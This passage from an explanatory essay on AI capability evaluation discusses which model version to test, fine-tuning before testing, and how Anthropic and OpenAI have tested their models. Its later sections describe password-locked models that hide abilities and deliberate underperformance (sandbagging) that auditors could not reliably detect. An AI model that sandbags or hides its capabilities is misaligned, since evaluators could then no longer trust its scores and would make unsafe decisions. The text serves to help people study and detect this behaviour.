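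Showing that an ability is absent is harder, because that requires an upper bound on C. A developer that argues from a low score has to assume that nobody else with a relevant budget could do much better. The evaluator can support this assumption by checking that doubling the effort no longer raises the score, that very different methods reach similar scores, and that the result fits the trend from smaller models. But an evaluator who had tried only move-by-move prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo, even with fine-tuning, would have underestimated its chess ability without any obvious sign of the mistake.

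### Product, released weights or pretrained weights

Which version to choose depends on what the evaluator is judging and who might use the model, since the budgeted definition does not identify either version as the real one.

Users of a deployed product can reach only the chat model, along with its filters and tools, so an evaluation of the product should use prompts, repeated attempts and tricks for getting past the safeguards. The base model's score says little about what these users can do, unless it shows an ability that the right prompt might bring out of the chat version. Evaluators should also distinguish ordinary users, who see the model's default behaviour, from a determined attacker, who may spend weeks on a single request.

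If a model's weights are released, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model. Refusals then offer little protection, so an unmodified chat model's score can be far below its capability. The evaluators' budget should reflect what outsiders could plausibly spend, including on data from stronger models. It should also allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, since a developer cannot withdraw the weights once people have copied them.

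An evaluation of the pretrained weights themselves should estimate what someone could build from them, such as a thief, a company with a licence or another team at the same developer. If they have a small budget, a few-shot score may be close to the best they could do. If they have the budget of a large laboratory, the finished chat model's score is a better guide, but even that is only a lower bound if someone else's post-training could be better.

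Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge gives 6% for the deployed product, 35% for the base model with a few-shot prompt, 58% for the helpful-only model and 63% for the chat model after fine-tuning on related questions. The 6% describes what an ordinary user gets, but it understates the model's capability because the safeguards hide knowledge the model has. A decision about releasing the chat weights should use the 63%, even though that figure doesn't describe how the product behaves for customers.

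### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Evaluators can also give every version the same further training before comparing scores. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) calls the resulting performance a model's *potential*. Soft-prompt tuning is a much lighter form of the same idea.

They tested 61 base and chat models with up to 14 billion weights on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Each benchmark had at least 1,000 training examples. For each model and benchmark, they fine-tuned a small number of additional weights in five passes over at most 50,000 examples. They tried three learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the weights, and used separate questions to choose the best result. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

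The main measure was Kendall's τ, used here for how closely two benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. The average τ rose from 0.52 without tuning to 0.76 with it, and τ improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better in (1 + τ)/2 of comparisons, so tuning raised agreement from about 76% to 88% and halved the number of disagreements.

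The rankings on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with short written answers, are the most relevant to comparing base and chat models. The study includes both versions of 24 models. Without tuning, the two versions of a model were on average 12 places apart out of 61. Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd as a base model and 24th as a chat model, and Yi-6B ranked 8th and 41st. After tuning, the average gap was less than five places. The Qwen versions ranked 3rd and 4th, and the Yi versions 19th and 21st.

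Most of the original gap on this benchmark therefore came from how well each version was prepared for the test. After tuning, the base version ranked higher in 22 of the 24 pairs, which could mean that chat training slightly reduced the models' recall of facts. But Zhang and colleagues adjusted the order within the margin of error to make two rankings agree as much as possible, so a difference of one or two places means little.

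They also measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. The base models' ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). For chat models, the agreement was much weaker (0.51). A base model's perplexity is thus useful for forecasting its potential, and measuring it requires no prompt or scoring rule. But part of the difference in agreement may arise because the base models included very small and old ones, such as GPT-2 and a 70-million-weight Pythia, which any sensible measure would rank near the bottom. The smallest chat models had about half a billion weights.

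A single number per model accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before tuning and 86% after it, and this number was higher for models pretrained with more compute. Zhang and colleagues infer that some apparent differences in skill come from how much each model had already been trained for a benchmark. However, several of the tests require similar skills, so a wider range of tests, including agent tasks, might reveal more than one kind of potential.

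Train-before-test clearly fits the budgeted definition, since it compares C across models at one fixed budget. Its scores are still lower bounds because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, adding a small number of weights may not adapt a model fully. The method also requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial providers do not readily give. The models without tuning received no solved examples, which often puts base models at a disadvantage. A good few-shot prompt might have achieved some of the same improvement with far fewer resources.

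Five passes over thousands of examples can teach a model facts and methods as well as an answer format, so the resulting score may reflect ability that the training created. That is acceptable when a company is choosing a model to adapt, because its customers will use the adapted model, but it is a problem for claims about what pretraining taught. A comparison model that lacks the relevant knowledge would help here too. If the same training raises its score just as much, the examples probably taught the material.

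### Can fine-tuning uncover an ability that a model hides?

Researchers have also built language models that behave like the chess program. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

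Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to fully recover the password-locked capability. Training on one task could also unlock other tasks, including some locked with a different password. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations but could grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked too.

Demonstrations have an advantage over grading when a model performs badly in every attempt, whether from inability or on purpose. Reinforcement learning then has no good attempts to strengthen, but a demonstration supplies one. For a task that no person can do well, however, the evaluator may have no demonstrations to offer.

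The locks in this experiment also came from a short round of fine-tuning, and a tendency that develops during a long training run may be harder to remove. Later research calls deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere split into two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably.

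In this case, training on a single correct demonstration of the task recovered the full performance of the models that were deliberately underperforming. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a sudden rise in score did not show which models had been underperforming. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model is, because the score after training is a better lower bound either way.

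Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers it plausible that current models could sandbag undetected in tests of their ability to act covertly. A base model may be less likely to sandbag, because nobody has trained it to pursue goals as an assistant. But a low score on a long task could reflect poor elicitation, so a base model cannot replace a fine-tuned model in these tests.

### Which versions developers have tested

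Which version evaluators test has depended on the kind of test. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from RLHF Book, connects the popular benchmarks of each period with what developers were training models to do. Tests of basic knowledge and chat style were prominent in 2022 and 2023, hard reasoning problems and tool use followed from 2024, and the newest tests consist of complete work tasks. As benchmarks follow the aims of post-training more closely, fewer of them suit a base model.

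Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) describes testing six snapshots of the model for dangerous abilities. They ranged from an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning to the released version, and included two helpful-only models. Different snapshots did best in different subjects. Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot when deciding which safeguards the model required.

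Taking the highest of the six scores treats each one as a lower bound on capability, since all the snapshots came from the same training effort. It also picks up some lucky results, as choosing among prompts does. For a safety decision, slightly overstating the model's danger is usually more acceptable than understating it. But a company that advertised the highest score as its product's performance would mislead its customers.

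OpenAI used fine-tuning to evaluate its open-weight gpt-oss model before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to web browsing, and trained the model as an agent on hacking challenges for cybersecurity. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas.

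Testing the unmodified chat model would have provided little evidence about this risk, since anyone could download the weights and continue the training. OpenAI's result is also a lower bound, but OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most people who might misuse the weights, so its result is better evidence of an upper limit on what they could achieve in the near future. It is weaker evidence of what well-funded groups could do with the same weights several years later.

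Outside evaluators depend on the access a developer grants. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give access before release to organisations such as METR, Apollo and the UK and US government institutes, and let them publish their results. An evaluator that can use only the finished product can test its safeguards and default behaviour, but a low score would not rule out a dangerous ability in the weights.

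### Matching the version to the purpose

The table lists common reasons for testing a model, the version that suits each one, and how the result is most likely to mislead.

| Purpose | Version and method | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what ordinary users get | Deployed chat model with its safeguards, asked ordinary questions | Mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge |
| Find out what a determined user can get | Deployed chat model, with many attempts to get past its safeguards | Too little effort or too few kinds of attack |
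| Look for dangerous abilities before release | Helpful-only model without filters, with good tools and fine-tuning on similar tasks | Sandbagging, or poor elicitation on long tasks |
| Decide whether to release weights | Every version due for release, after fine-tuning for the dangerous task | Assuming that outsiders will spend no more than the evaluator did |
| Judge what someone could build from pretrained weights | The best available post-trained version, plus fine-tuned base weights | Assuming that the developer's own post-training is the best possible |
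| Choose a model to adapt for a task | Base and chat versions after identical fine-tuning | Relying on scores without tuning, which favour models that have practised for the test |
| Study what pretraining taught | Base model from before midtraining, if available, with few-shot prompts | Mistaking trouble with the prompt for missing knowledge |
| Measure the effect of post-training | Base and chat versions, each with the same examples as a document and in the template | Attributing an effect of the prompt to the weights |
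| Predict people's behaviour or obtain calibrated probabilities | Base model with a document-like prompt, checked on known outcomes | Assuming good calibration where the model has to reason at length |
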